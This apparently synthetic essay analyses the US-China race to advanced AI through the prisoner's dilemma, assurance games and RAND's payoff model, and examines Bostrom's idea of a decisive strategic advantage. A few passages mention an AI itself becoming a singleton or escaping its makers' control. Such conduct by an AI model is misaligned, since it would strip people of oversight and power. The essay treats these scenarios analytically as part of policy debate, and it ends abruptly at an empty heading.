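# Winner-take-all beliefs and the prisoner's dilemma in the race to advanced AI

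## The prisoner's dilemma and the race to advanced AI

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up with less than they could have had. Political scientists have long used it to think about arms races, and people now often use it to describe the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence. Companies in both countries are trying to build much more capable systems with their governments' backing. The US government restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and the White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

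The comparison rests on a belief that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain lasting military and economic dominance. An advocate of racing, quoted in the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, says, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." On that view, a state that slows down to make its systems safe may lose everything to a rival that does not. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts his model of the two countries from a prisoner's dilemma played once. *The Selfish Moratorium* describes the same reasoning as the standard case against a moratorium on the most advanced systems, but argues that racing is not always a state's best choice.

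### What the states would be racing to build

Writers use several terms for advanced AI, and the differences affect how plausible the winner-take-all belief is. Transformative AI means AI with effects on the economy and on power comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Because the term describes effects, many specialised systems together could qualify. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition. Superintelligence, a term associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains.

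*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the belief in a decisive advantage for the winner applies best to superintelligence. A state might profit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even if another state built it first. And if transformative AI spread as gradually as industrial machinery did, rivals could probably keep rough military parity. So anyone who claims that the first to build advanced AI takes everything should specify whether they mean AGI, transformative AI or superintelligence.

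### Four payoffs

The game has two players, states A and B. Each chooses once between restraint and acceleration, without knowing the other's choice. Restraint means continuing to develop AI at a pace that leaves room for safety, and acceleration means going faster at safety's expense.

Abraham and colleagues set up their model in the same way. They assume that governments guide the pace of development, so firms are not players. This is a large simplification, since firms have their own reasons to hurry, and we can infer little about two companies from a result about two states in such a model.

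Four things can happen to a state, and game theorists have a name for each payoff:

- the temptation payoff (T), for accelerating while the other shows restraint;
- the reward (R), when both show restraint;
- the punishment (P), when both accelerate;
- the sucker's payoff (S), for showing restraint while the other accelerates.

In a prisoner's dilemma a state ranks them in exactly that order, T > R > P > S. With 4 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst, and A's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

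| | B: restraint | B: acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| **A: restraint** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A: acceleration** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from acceleration. If B accelerates, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from acceleration. A does better by accelerating in both cases, so acceleration is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both accelerate and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had shown restraint.

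For the argument to hold, each player only has to know its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out. Neither state has to misread the other or wish it harm. Mutual acceleration is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

The game originated at RAND, where in early 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two suspects in separate cells, each offered freedom for betraying the other. The players in the experiment did not defect every time, although constant defection is the equilibrium of the hundred-round game. John Nash commented that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game played only once. Repetition can make restraint rational under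 some conditions, but the matrix above describes a single play.

### When trust is enough

Swapping the two highest payoffs, so that mutual restraint is worth 4 and accelerating against a restrained rival is worth 3, produces an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. A now does best to show restraint if B does, but still does best to accelerate if B accelerates, because 2 beats 1. This game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration, and both states prefer the first.

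The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one may still leave his post because he suspects that another has misunderstood the plan or distrusts a third hunter, and voicing the suspicion makes it worse.

The amount of trust that restraint requires depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, restraint has the higher expected payoff for A if A thinks B is more likely than not to show restraint. If the sucker's payoff falls from 1 to −7 and the others stay the same, A needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that B will show restraint. A state can therefore sincerely want mutual restraint and still race if it thinks the penalty for misplaced trust is severe enough.

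In the prisoner's dilemma, trust alone cannot produce restraint. Even if A is certain that B will show restraint, A earns 4 by accelerating and only 3 by showing restraint too. If one state moves first in an assurance game, it shows restraint, the second sees this and follows, and both get the outcome they most prefer. In a prisoner's dilemma, the second state would take advantage of the first one's restraint, so the first, foreseeing this, accelerates at once. A treaty with good inspection could therefore settle an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma played only once it would also have to change the payoffs, for instance by penalising cheating.

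Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both states show restraint, 2 if it accelerates alone, 1 if both accelerate and 0 if it alone shows restraint. (Their table matches their text only if the column player's payoff is read first.) On those numbers, restraint requires little trust, since a state should choose it whenever it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

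The threshold is so low because they value mutual restraint very highly and put the sucker's payoff only one point below the punishment. They justify the small gap by arguing that mutual acceleration is already very bad, since a race risks war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and the collapse of liberal democracy even in the winning country. Someone who thinks life under a rival's superintelligence would be far worse than a dangerous race would widen that gap, and the trust required would rise quickly.

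Which game the states are in thus depends on their payoffs, or on what they believe their payoffs to be. In a single model by Abraham and colleagues, states face a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared risk, and an assurance game when the risk is larger.

### Greed and fear

A state can have two motives for accelerating, greed and fear, and Simpson and Van Vugt give a simple way to measure each in *Sex Differences in Cooperation*. Greed is the temptation payoff minus the reward (T − R), which is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. Fear is the punishment minus the sucker's payoff (P − S), which is what a player avoids losing by not being the only one to cooperate. These definitions also apply to states, but the paper's findings about behaviour do not, because they come from experiments with individual people.

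In the matrix above, greed and fear both equal 1. In the assurance game, greed is negative, and only fear can lead a state to accelerate. The game called Chicken has greed but no fear. Mutual defection is its worst outcome, so a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating.

Abraham and colleagues consider Chicken unrealistic for AGI, though it seems to suit a technology that might destroy both sides. Their model assumes that one accelerating state is enough to expose both to the full danger, so the other would lower its own chance of being first by holding back, without reducing the risk. They list this assumption as open to change. If a second accelerating state made catastrophe more likely, holding back would have some benefit.

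Most arguments for racing appeal to fear. In the American version, as Katzke and Futerman describe it, the United States must build superintelligence first because it could not tolerate an adversary doing so, not because it seeks conquest. Taken literally, that describes an assurance game. To make it a prisoner's dilemma, an advocate would have to add that the United States should accelerate even if it knew that China was holding back. Some would say so, perhaps because they expect an American lead to be good for the world, but that is a separate claim that needs its own defence.

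Exploitation and self-protection are harder to tell apart when governments consider how a rival may act in the future. A government may accept that its rival is showing restraint today but doubt that it will still do so in five years. If it accelerates for that reason, outsiders see it as exploiting the rival's restraint, even though the government sees the move as insurance.

### Cooperation between states that no authority can bind

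That last worry is one of several that the American political scientist Robert Jervis brought together in his classic article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He begins from the fact that no world government can make states keep their promises, and leaders cannot bind their successors. He adds the security dilemma of the title, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping lanes, but the same navy could threaten any country with a coast or colonies.

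According to Jervis, cooperation becomes more likely when the reward for mutual cooperation is higher, the sucker's payoff is milder, or the temptation payoff is lower. A worse punishment for mutual defection also helps, because states that dread a breakdown have more reason to avoid one. Apart from the payoffs, each side is more likely to cooperate if it expects the other to do so.

This does not apply directly to the matrix above. In a single prisoner's dilemma, acceleration remains the dominant choice unless the order of the payoffs changes, so small changes that preserve the order have no effect. Jervis is mostly considering stag hunts and repeated prisoner's dilemmas between states, where the size of each payoff matters as well as its rank.

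He gives the greatest weight to the sucker's payoff, writing that fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma most strongly. He adds that international life is less brutal than it might be because states are hard to destroy. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does, while one that cannot has to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger.

Jervis gives an example from the early Cold War that is close to the present debate. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought America had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps gave different advice because they disagreed about how bad it would be to come second. Jervis stresses that decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, which may not match their actual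 situation.

Jervis also gives an example of how such rankings go wrong. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared three cases: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. Building came out ahead. The memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis. Anyone who argues that "if we don't build it, they will" has left out the same case.

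If each side is willing to cooperate when it expects the other to, inspection can give both some of the confidence they lack that the other will cooperate. Jervis adds that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee what a rival will want later, though it can give warning. How useful the warning is depends on how much a state could lose before it had time to respond.

If a state believes that the first to reach advanced AI takes everything, its temptation payoff seems bound to rise and its sucker's payoff to fall. Jervis's account suggests that each change makes cooperation harder. Whether together they turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma depends on how large the prize is and how much a reckless race would harm both sides. The belief could also be mistaken, even if it is widely held. For it to be true, a lead in AI would have to last, or grow, long enough for its holder to turn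 it into economic and military dominance that a rival could not undo.

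## What a decisive strategic advantage is

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Nick Bostrom, who writes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a project has one if it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project in his sense could belong to a government, a company or a small group of researchers, so a decisive strategic advantage would not necessarily be a victory for any state.

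A decisive strategic advantage is defined by what its holder could do. Using it could produce what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. His earlier note *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes a singleton's two main powers, which are to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. States could also create one by agreement, without anyone first gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

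A leader could become a singleton by using its lead to stop others from catching up. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. Anyone who expects lasting dominance has to assume that the leader will block its rivals somehow, because rivals have usually eroded technological leads by copying and investing.

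### How long the lead has to last

Bostrom's answer depends on the length of the takeoff, his term for the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none may ever be far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of intermediate length could produce either outcome.

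To estimate realistic leads, Bostrom looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The leader was ahead by about 49 months with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb and 60 with missiles that carry several separately targeted warheads. The gap was about four months for satellites and intercontinental missiles, and one month for human spaceflight. All of these leads are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. But all six technologies are hardware, and Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a closer match for AI. For example, British government cryptographers knew two central ideas of modern encryption in the early 1970s, several years before academics discovered them independently.

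A lead of a given length can matter more at the end of a takeoff than at the beginning. In one of his examples, the takeoff lasts a year and one project starts six months before the other. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI's own work begins to drive most of its improvement, and the AI reaches strong superintelligence over the last three. When the leader finishes in month 12, the follower is only six months into its own takeoff, three months short of the point where progress speeds up. The lead is still six months, but the gap in capability has become enormous.

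If nobody interfered, the follower would finish in month 18. The leader's advantage becomes permanent in this example only because the leader has time to disable its competitors first. So the lead has to be longer than the time it takes to act on it, which depends on what the leader needs to do. Bostrom's numbers are illustrative. If progress were even throughout the year, the gap would be smaller, and a follower that stole the leader's work could close it.

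It is less clear whether slower progress could also produce a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that it could, even if AI developed like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He later called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

### Lesser advantages

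A first-mover advantage is any benefit from arriving first, however small or brief. A temporary lead, even a large one, is not decisive if the rival can catch up and the leader does nothing irreversible in the meantime.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study by Sytsma (2026), describes how an economic lead could become lasting. AI capability, the use of AI across the economy and investment reinforce one another, and the leader pulls away until the follower has no workable policy that would restore the balance in time. Sytsma calls this a decisive economic advantage. It gives the leader the capacity to dominate, which Sytsma distinguishes from the political intention to do so. It could result from a decisive strategic advantage, but it could also grow out of a modest early lead.

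Katzke and Futerman write of a decisive military advantage over states that lack superintelligence. To gain one, a state must advance its military capability too quickly for rivals' own projects to keep pace. The leap must also undermine nuclear deterrence, so that rivals can no longer credibly threaten retaliation. Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage is broader because it does not have to involve force. He imagines a leader whose propaganda is so effective that other populations choose to disarm.

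A state has ordinary great-power primacy when it is the strongest state but others can still refuse its demands. Katzke and Futerman observed in late 2024 that most American politicians wanted to keep a general technological lead over China, a goal that does not require a race to superintelligence.

Mateusz's essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, gives examples of how little primacy can achieve. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet on his reading it failed to get the political outcome it wanted in any of them. Another example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where a few dozen to a few hundred people with stone-age tools have violently resisted all attempts at contact. He concedes that industrial countries have little to gain there, so this example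 is better evidence about their willingness to dominate than about their ability.

### Three tests and four cases

We can separate these ideas with three tests:

- Size: could the holder prevail over all its rivals together?
- Duration: would the advantage outlast the rivals' efforts to catch up?
- Use: could the government exploit the advantage, and would it?

Bostrom's definition specifies how large the advantage must be and only implies how long it must last. It does not address whether a state uses the advantage, but a state that does not use it will not gain lasting dominance from it.

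The size test is demanding because rivals can combine. Members of Katja Grace's reading group *Superintelligence 7* (2014) discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One member objected that the team would not need to outproduce everyone if it could overpower the world's main armies. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a thousandfold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. But a great power with a quarter of world output would only need to triple its own output to match everyone else combined, assuming that the others' output did not grow.

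Here is how the tests apply to four invented cases:

| Case | Size | Duration | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A six-month lead that closes | Perhaps, briefly | No | Not in time |
| A state that could disarm a rival but not govern it | In war only | If it can prevent rearmament | In part |
| A state that could dominate but would not | Yes | Only while rivals stay behind | No |
| An advantage held by a company or by the AI itself | Yes | Yes | Not by the government |

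If state A reaches superintelligence six months before state B and spends the time growing richer and improving its weapons, but B then catches up, A has had only a first-mover advantage, though perhaps a valuable one. Its lead is as long as the one in Bostrom's example, but A did not stop B's project. Whether a six-month lead is decisive therefore depends on what the leader could do in that time, and whether it would do it.

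Suppose state A could destroy state B's nuclear forces without suffering retaliation, but could not run B's cities or make its officials obey. A would have a decisive military advantage, but whether it would have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense depends on how much control domination involves. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, and that the holder may need to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones.

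People on both sides of the debate use Iraq to make their case. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, advocates an American race to superintelligence. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) describes how, in the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology crushed the Iraqi army in a hundred-hour ground war. Mateusz has in mind the attempt to change how Iraq was governed. Both examples are fair, but defeating an army is different from ruling a country. The distinction might not reassure B much, since a disarmed state is at its rival's mercy even if the rival cannot govern it.

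A state could plausibly have the power to dominate the world and choose not to use it. The United States did not try to conquer the world while it alone had nuclear weapons. Bostrom gives several reasons why a human organisation might hold back. A state will not normally risk all its territory for a ten per cent chance of expanding it tenfold. Its leaders may have moral limits, doubt that a takeover would go as planned, or fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, then thirty-five of the sixty could do the same to the other twenty-five, so each member has a reason to uphold the existing rules.

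A large enough lead would weaken some of these restraints. Bostrom thinks a first strike would be much more tempting if a state could disarm every other country at the press of a button without killing anyone. Scott Alexander similarly writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the first state to get superintelligence would have a strong incentive to use it at once, perhaps to change a rival's regime without bloodshed. A government that waited would also risk failing the duration test, since its rivals would keep working.

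What a company could do with the advantage depends largely on its government. Bostrom expects governments to try to nationalise any project they think is close to a takeoff, though he warns that intelligence agencies might miss such a project. Christiano thought a state was more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize the world's resources. Grace added that the United States as a whole might have dominated the world with the atomic bomb, but that a small group within it could hardly have done so.

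If the AI itself holds the advantage, there may be a singleton, but neither state has won. An AI that acts as a single agent would not run the risk of disloyal conspirators, and it might be less cautious than a government. In the game between A and B, the state that accelerated would not get its temptation payoff, because it would have lost to the AI it built.

### From being first to lasting dominance

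The belief that the first state to build advanced AI gains lasting dominance combines four premises:

1. The first state's lead holds or grows for long enough to matter.
2. The lead becomes economic dominance.
3. The lead, or the wealth that comes from it, becomes military dominance over all rivals, including nuclear powers.
4. The government keeps control of the advantage and uses it to make its dominance last.

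The economic premise is the easiest to drop. Aschenbrenner thinks the earliest superintelligences might be enough for a decisive advantage before anyone has deployed them widely, for instance by hacking and shutting down a rival's military. If he is right, showing that AI will transform the economy slowly rebuts only part of the argument. The premise that the government controls and uses the AI is harder to drop, because otherwise a state that develops advanced AI first may still not dominate.

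If the conclusion requires all four premises, a person can be fairly confident in each and much less confident in the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 41 per cent. A government that fears coming second might still race on those odds, but it should weigh the risk of falling behind against the dangers of racing.

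Even someone who accepts all four premises has not yet shown that a state should race. Mateusz makes this clear by dividing the American case for racing into four theses of his own:

- The theoretical thesis is that some possible AI technology would give a present-day superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- The beneficial hegemony thesis is that it would be good for the United States to get this advantage first, other things being equal.
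- The practical thesis is that the United States can get it in current conditions, soon enough to justify the investment.
- The race optimality thesis is that trying to get it is America's best way to ensure that its values prevail, even if rivals react with hostility.

The numbered premises state what the theoretical and practical theses would require. The other two theses are about whether American dominance would be desirable and whether a race is the best way to pursue it. On the last point, Mateusz notes that the United States could finish ahead of China without being better off than it would be under another policy. An arms race can leave both sides worse off even if one gains relative power. China might also sabotage an American project or attack it before it succeeded.

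He doubts the practical thesis, but he sets a higher standard than Bostrom does, because his decisive advantage would have to let the United States impose its values without causing morally unacceptable harm. A state that could take over the world only by killing millions of people would meet Bostrom's definition but not this one. Some of the disagreement about whether a decisive advantage is achievable may therefore come from using different definitions.

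According to Mateusz, people usually debate whether to race and say little about the other three theses. This is only partly true of Aschenbrenner, who argues at length that a superintelligent dictatorship could become permanent. He says he fears this because he does not know which values are right and trusts free societies to correct their errors. He also argues for racing over a treaty, which he thinks would be too easy to break.

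Aschenbrenner states the military premise most forcefully. He expects a lead of a couple of years to bring complete dominance even over a nuclear power, and thinks a few months might be enough if the takeoff is rapid. He also states the economic premise, predicting that the leading countries' output would far exceed everyone else's within a decade. He is less sure that the American lead will hold, because he thinks China could build more computing capacity and steal the key algorithms, or even a finished AI system, unless American companies greatly improve their security.

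He also hopes to put the government in control. He warns that superhuman AI may be hard to control and wants the United States to have a lead large enough to slow down at critical moments. He wants the country to use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear weapons.

Mateusz complains that most advocates do not explain what the United States would do with its lead. He makes an exception for Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support it. The coalition would grow until its adversaries were better off joining. Amodei says that even a temporary advantage might be enough to start, but the plan depends on keeping China behind while the coalition grows. Mateusz doubts that export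 controls can do this for long. He also doubts that the United States would attack China to stop it from catching up, and if it would not, he sees little point in racing for the ability to do so.

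## How the prize for being first creates temptation and fear

A government can act on these premises even if all of them are false. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on the race, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for stability than how fast it is actually approaching. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise describes an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. With the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, we can calculate how large the expected prize must be to turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

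### RAND's four payoffs

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of two states will develop AGI first. That state gets a payoff of A and the other gets B, so the prize gap is A − B. Both payoffs are positive, because the second state can still adopt the technology later. A includes everything a state expects to gain from being first, such as new markets and military advantage, discounted for delay and uncertainty.

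If both states make the same choice, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the restrained state arrives first with probability x, which is below one half, and the accelerating state with probability 1 − x. If either state accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of uncontrolled AI, misuse or war between great powers.

The cost c covers only the danger that acceleration adds. If a government thought AGI was equally dangerous at any pace, it would put c close to zero, however much it feared AGI, and in the model it would have almost no reason to slow down.

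The formulas below are RAND's, but the values A = 100, x = 0.3 and c = 10 are invented to show how the formulas work.

| Payoff | Formula | If B = 20 | If B = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 78 |
| Reward (R) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 80 |
| Punishment (P) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 70 |
| Sucker's payoff (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 62 |

For example, when B is 20, a state that accelerates alone has a 70 per cent chance of getting 100 and a 30 per cent chance of getting 20. The average is 76, which the danger reduces to 66. Mutual restraint yields only 60, so the state is tempted to accelerate, and the payoffs have the order of a prisoner's dilemma. When B is 60, mutual restraint yields 80 and accelerating alone yields 78, so this is an assurance game.

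### Greed and fear in the model

Accelerating raises a state's chance of arriving first by 0.5 − x, whatever its rival does. In the example, the chance rises by 20 percentage points, from 50 to 70 per cent against a restrained rival and from 30 to 50 per cent against an accelerating one. Multiplying this increase by the prize gap gives (0.5 − x)(A − B), which we can call the racing gain. It is 16 when B is 20 and 8 when B is 60.

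The cost of accelerating does depend on the rival. It is c if the rival is showing restraint, but nothing if the rival is already accelerating, since a second racer adds no danger in RAND's model. Subtracting RAND's payoffs from one another gives the two motives:

- Greed: T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c
- Fear: P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Abraham and colleagues' condition for a prisoner's dilemma is that the greed term is positive, or (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, although they do not divide the incentive in this way. The other requirements follow from their assumptions. In the example, the condition holds when the prize gap is above 50, so one game changes to the other when the second prize is 50.

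The threshold depends heavily on how much acceleration helps. If it raised a state's chance of winning by 5 percentage points instead of 20, the gap would have to exceed 200. So a large prize does not by itself create a prisoner's dilemma, because a state has little reason to take risks that barely change who wins. Abraham and colleagues also mention that acceleration could backfire, for instance if accidents caused a public backlash that stalled development.

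A prisoner's dilemma also requires some danger. R − P equals c, so if c were zero, two accelerating states would be no worse off than two restrained ones. With a racing gain of 16, there is a dilemma only if c is between 0 and 16. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is similar. In any one round, two players earn 2 each if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both choose the safe one. Over the whole race, playing safe throughout is worth 59, while playing unsafe throughout is worth 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Both players are therefore worse off playing unsafe if the risk of disaster is above about 13 per cent.

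If c rose from 10 to 160 while B stayed at 20, greed would fall from 6 to −144, but fear would still be 16. A state certain that its rival would accelerate would therefore accelerate too, even if it considered the race extremely dangerous.

A greater danger, represented by a higher c, makes restraint more attractive to a state that is unsure what its rival will do. In this model, restraint is the better choice when the probability that the rival will also show restraint exceeds the racing gain divided by c. With B at 60 and c at 10, a state needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. If c were 80, it would need to be only a little more than 10 per cent sure. Two governments that both recognised a very large danger could therefore choose restraint without much trust, as long as neither had firm evidence that the other was racing.

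The word "greed" is a little misleading here, since a state that doesn't want to dominate anyone could have a positive greed term simply because it dreads coming second. When B falls from 60 to 20, the temptation payoff drops from 78 to 66, but the reward for mutual restraint drops further, from 80 to 60, so accelerating alone becomes tempting. Even if both states show restraint, one of them will still come second, and each wants to reduce its chance of being that one.

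An agreement between states not to build superintelligence would remove the risk of coming second for as long as it held, but an agreement to slow down would leave that risk in place. In RAND's model, restraint means developing AGI more carefully. In the model in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, it means not building superintelligence, so nobody wins or loses if both sides hold back. The payoff for losing does not affect whether the game in that model is a prisoner's dilemma.

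Economists have studied whether people respond more to greed or to fear. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that an index of risk, which corresponds to fear, best explained how often people cooperated in games played once. Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation in PD Games*, found that both fear and greed helped predict behaviour. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed Mengel's data and found that neither greed nor fear had a significant effect once they excluded games that did not meet the full definition of a prisoner's dilemma. In their own three experiments, with 1,993 people, the most robust finding was that cooperation rose with R − P, the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

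In RAND's model, R − P equals c, so states that behaved like those participants would race less as the shared danger grew, even where accelerating was still the dominant choice. But these results are weak evidence about governments, because the participants in the main experiments were students and online workers playing for money.

### What makes second place bad

The prize gap depends partly on how the states regard each other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, after multiplying the rival's by a "rivalry coefficient". Safety work slows capability growth, so each state does as little of it as possible. This result is almost automatic because the measure of security has no term for danger from the AI itself. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while misalignment (AI pursuing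 goals its makers did not intend) is a prospective one.

In RAND's model, rivalry can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma even if the technology and the prizes stay the same. Suppose the prizes are 100 for coming first and 60 for coming second, but each state resents its rival's gains and counts half of the rival's prize as a loss to itself. Coming first is then worth 70 and coming second is worth 10. The gap has grown from 40 to 60, so if the danger still counts for 10, the game is now a prisoner's dilemma.

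The value of second place also depends on what the winner would do to the loser. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage and tries to signal that it would not use it to violate its rival's sovereignty, hoping to dissuade the rival from attacking while it still can. In the example, suppose B is 60 if the winner leaves the loser alone and 20 if it does not. A state must then be more than 75 per cent confident that the winner would leave it alone before the game becomes one of assurance.

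### A small chance of total victory

Few governments can be certain whether arriving first would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose a government thinks the prize gap would be 1,000 with such an advantage and 20 without it. If the government assigns a probability of p to a decisive advantage, the expected gap is 20 + 980p, which passes the threshold of 50 when p rises above about 3 per cent.

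| Believed chance of a decisive advantage | Expected prize gap | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 40% |
| 1% | 30 | 60% |
| 2% | 40 | 79% |
| 3% | 49 | 99% |
| 4% | 59 | No amount is enough |

The belief that a decisive advantage is possible makes cooperation harder even when it is too weak to create a prisoner's dilemma. A government that considers such an advantage impossible should show restraint if it is more than 40 per cent sure that its rival will too. A government that sees a 2 per cent chance of one has to be almost 80 per cent sure.

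The 3 per cent figure depends on invented payoffs. If a decisive advantage widened the gap to 200 instead of 1,000, the belief would have to reach about 17 per cent. The calculation also treats a 3 per cent chance of gaining 1,000 as worth 30, but a real government might ignore such a small chance or become obsessed with it.

The lopsided payoffs weaken the sceptical argument that lasting dominance is unlikely because it requires four premises to hold together. Someone who gives each premise only a 42 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, still gives lasting dominance about a 3 per cent chance, and even a small chance of so large a prize can create temptation and fear.

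In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, so he sees less reason to take costly or extreme measures out of fear that China will get AGI first. A government might find his argument persuasive and still think there is a 10 per cent chance that he is wrong. In the example, that much doubt would be enough to create a prisoner's dilemma.

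A larger gap also makes the dilemma harder to solve by treaty. When B is 20, a penalty of more than 6 would remove the temptation to cheat. If a government were convinced that the gap was 1,000, its greed term would be 190, and the penalty would have to exceed that. Katzke and Futerman think no realistic commitment between states could change the relative payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake. This is partly why it matters so much to them that the race is a trust dilemma, which does not require such a penalty.

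### Unlikely catastrophes count too

The obvious reply is that a small probability of catastrophe should raise c, just as a small probability of total victory raises the prize gap. Suppose a government sees a 10 per cent chance of a decisive advantage. Its expected gap is 118 and its racing gain is 23.6, well above the danger of c = 10. Suppose it also believes that acceleration adds a small chance of a disaster in which each state would lose 1,000. If that chance is above about 1.4 per cent, c exceeds 23.6 and the game becomes an assurance game again.

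In this example, a percentage point of catastrophe has about five times the effect of a percentage point of total victory. Acceleration raises the state's chance of winning by only 20 points, so only a fifth of any increase in the prize gap adds to the gain from racing, while the state bears all of any increase in c. Anyone who uses small probabilities to justify racing therefore has to explain why they should not count at least as much against it.

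*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same point in a simpler model, in which a state that builds superintelligence either wins or causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A 10 per cent chance of ruin is enough to make the game a stag hunt if ruin is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent is enough if it is 99 times as bad. The essay calls the first ratio conservative and the second plausible.

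One reader objected that winning could be at least as good as ruin is bad, because the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own values. If the two were equal, the chance of ruin would have to be above 50 per cent for the expected loss to exceed the expected gain. The reader added that real decision makers do not reason this way. That seems right, but it also means that they could weigh the prize against ruin in almost any ratio. The later comparison of the catastrophe with the prize will need estimates of how likely catastrophe is as well as how much each outcome matters.

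Even a very high c leaves the fear term alone, so unlikely catastrophes do not cancel unlikely victories completely.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar division in six runs of a RAND exercise. Participants advised a fictional US president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI itself and asked for government support. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

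In the model's terms, the two groups disagreed about the sizes of A − B and c. The pattern matches what the model predicts, but we cannot tell from the exercise whether those beliefs caused the recommendations, since people who already favoured confrontation may also have been more willing to believe in a large prize.

### One believer may be enough

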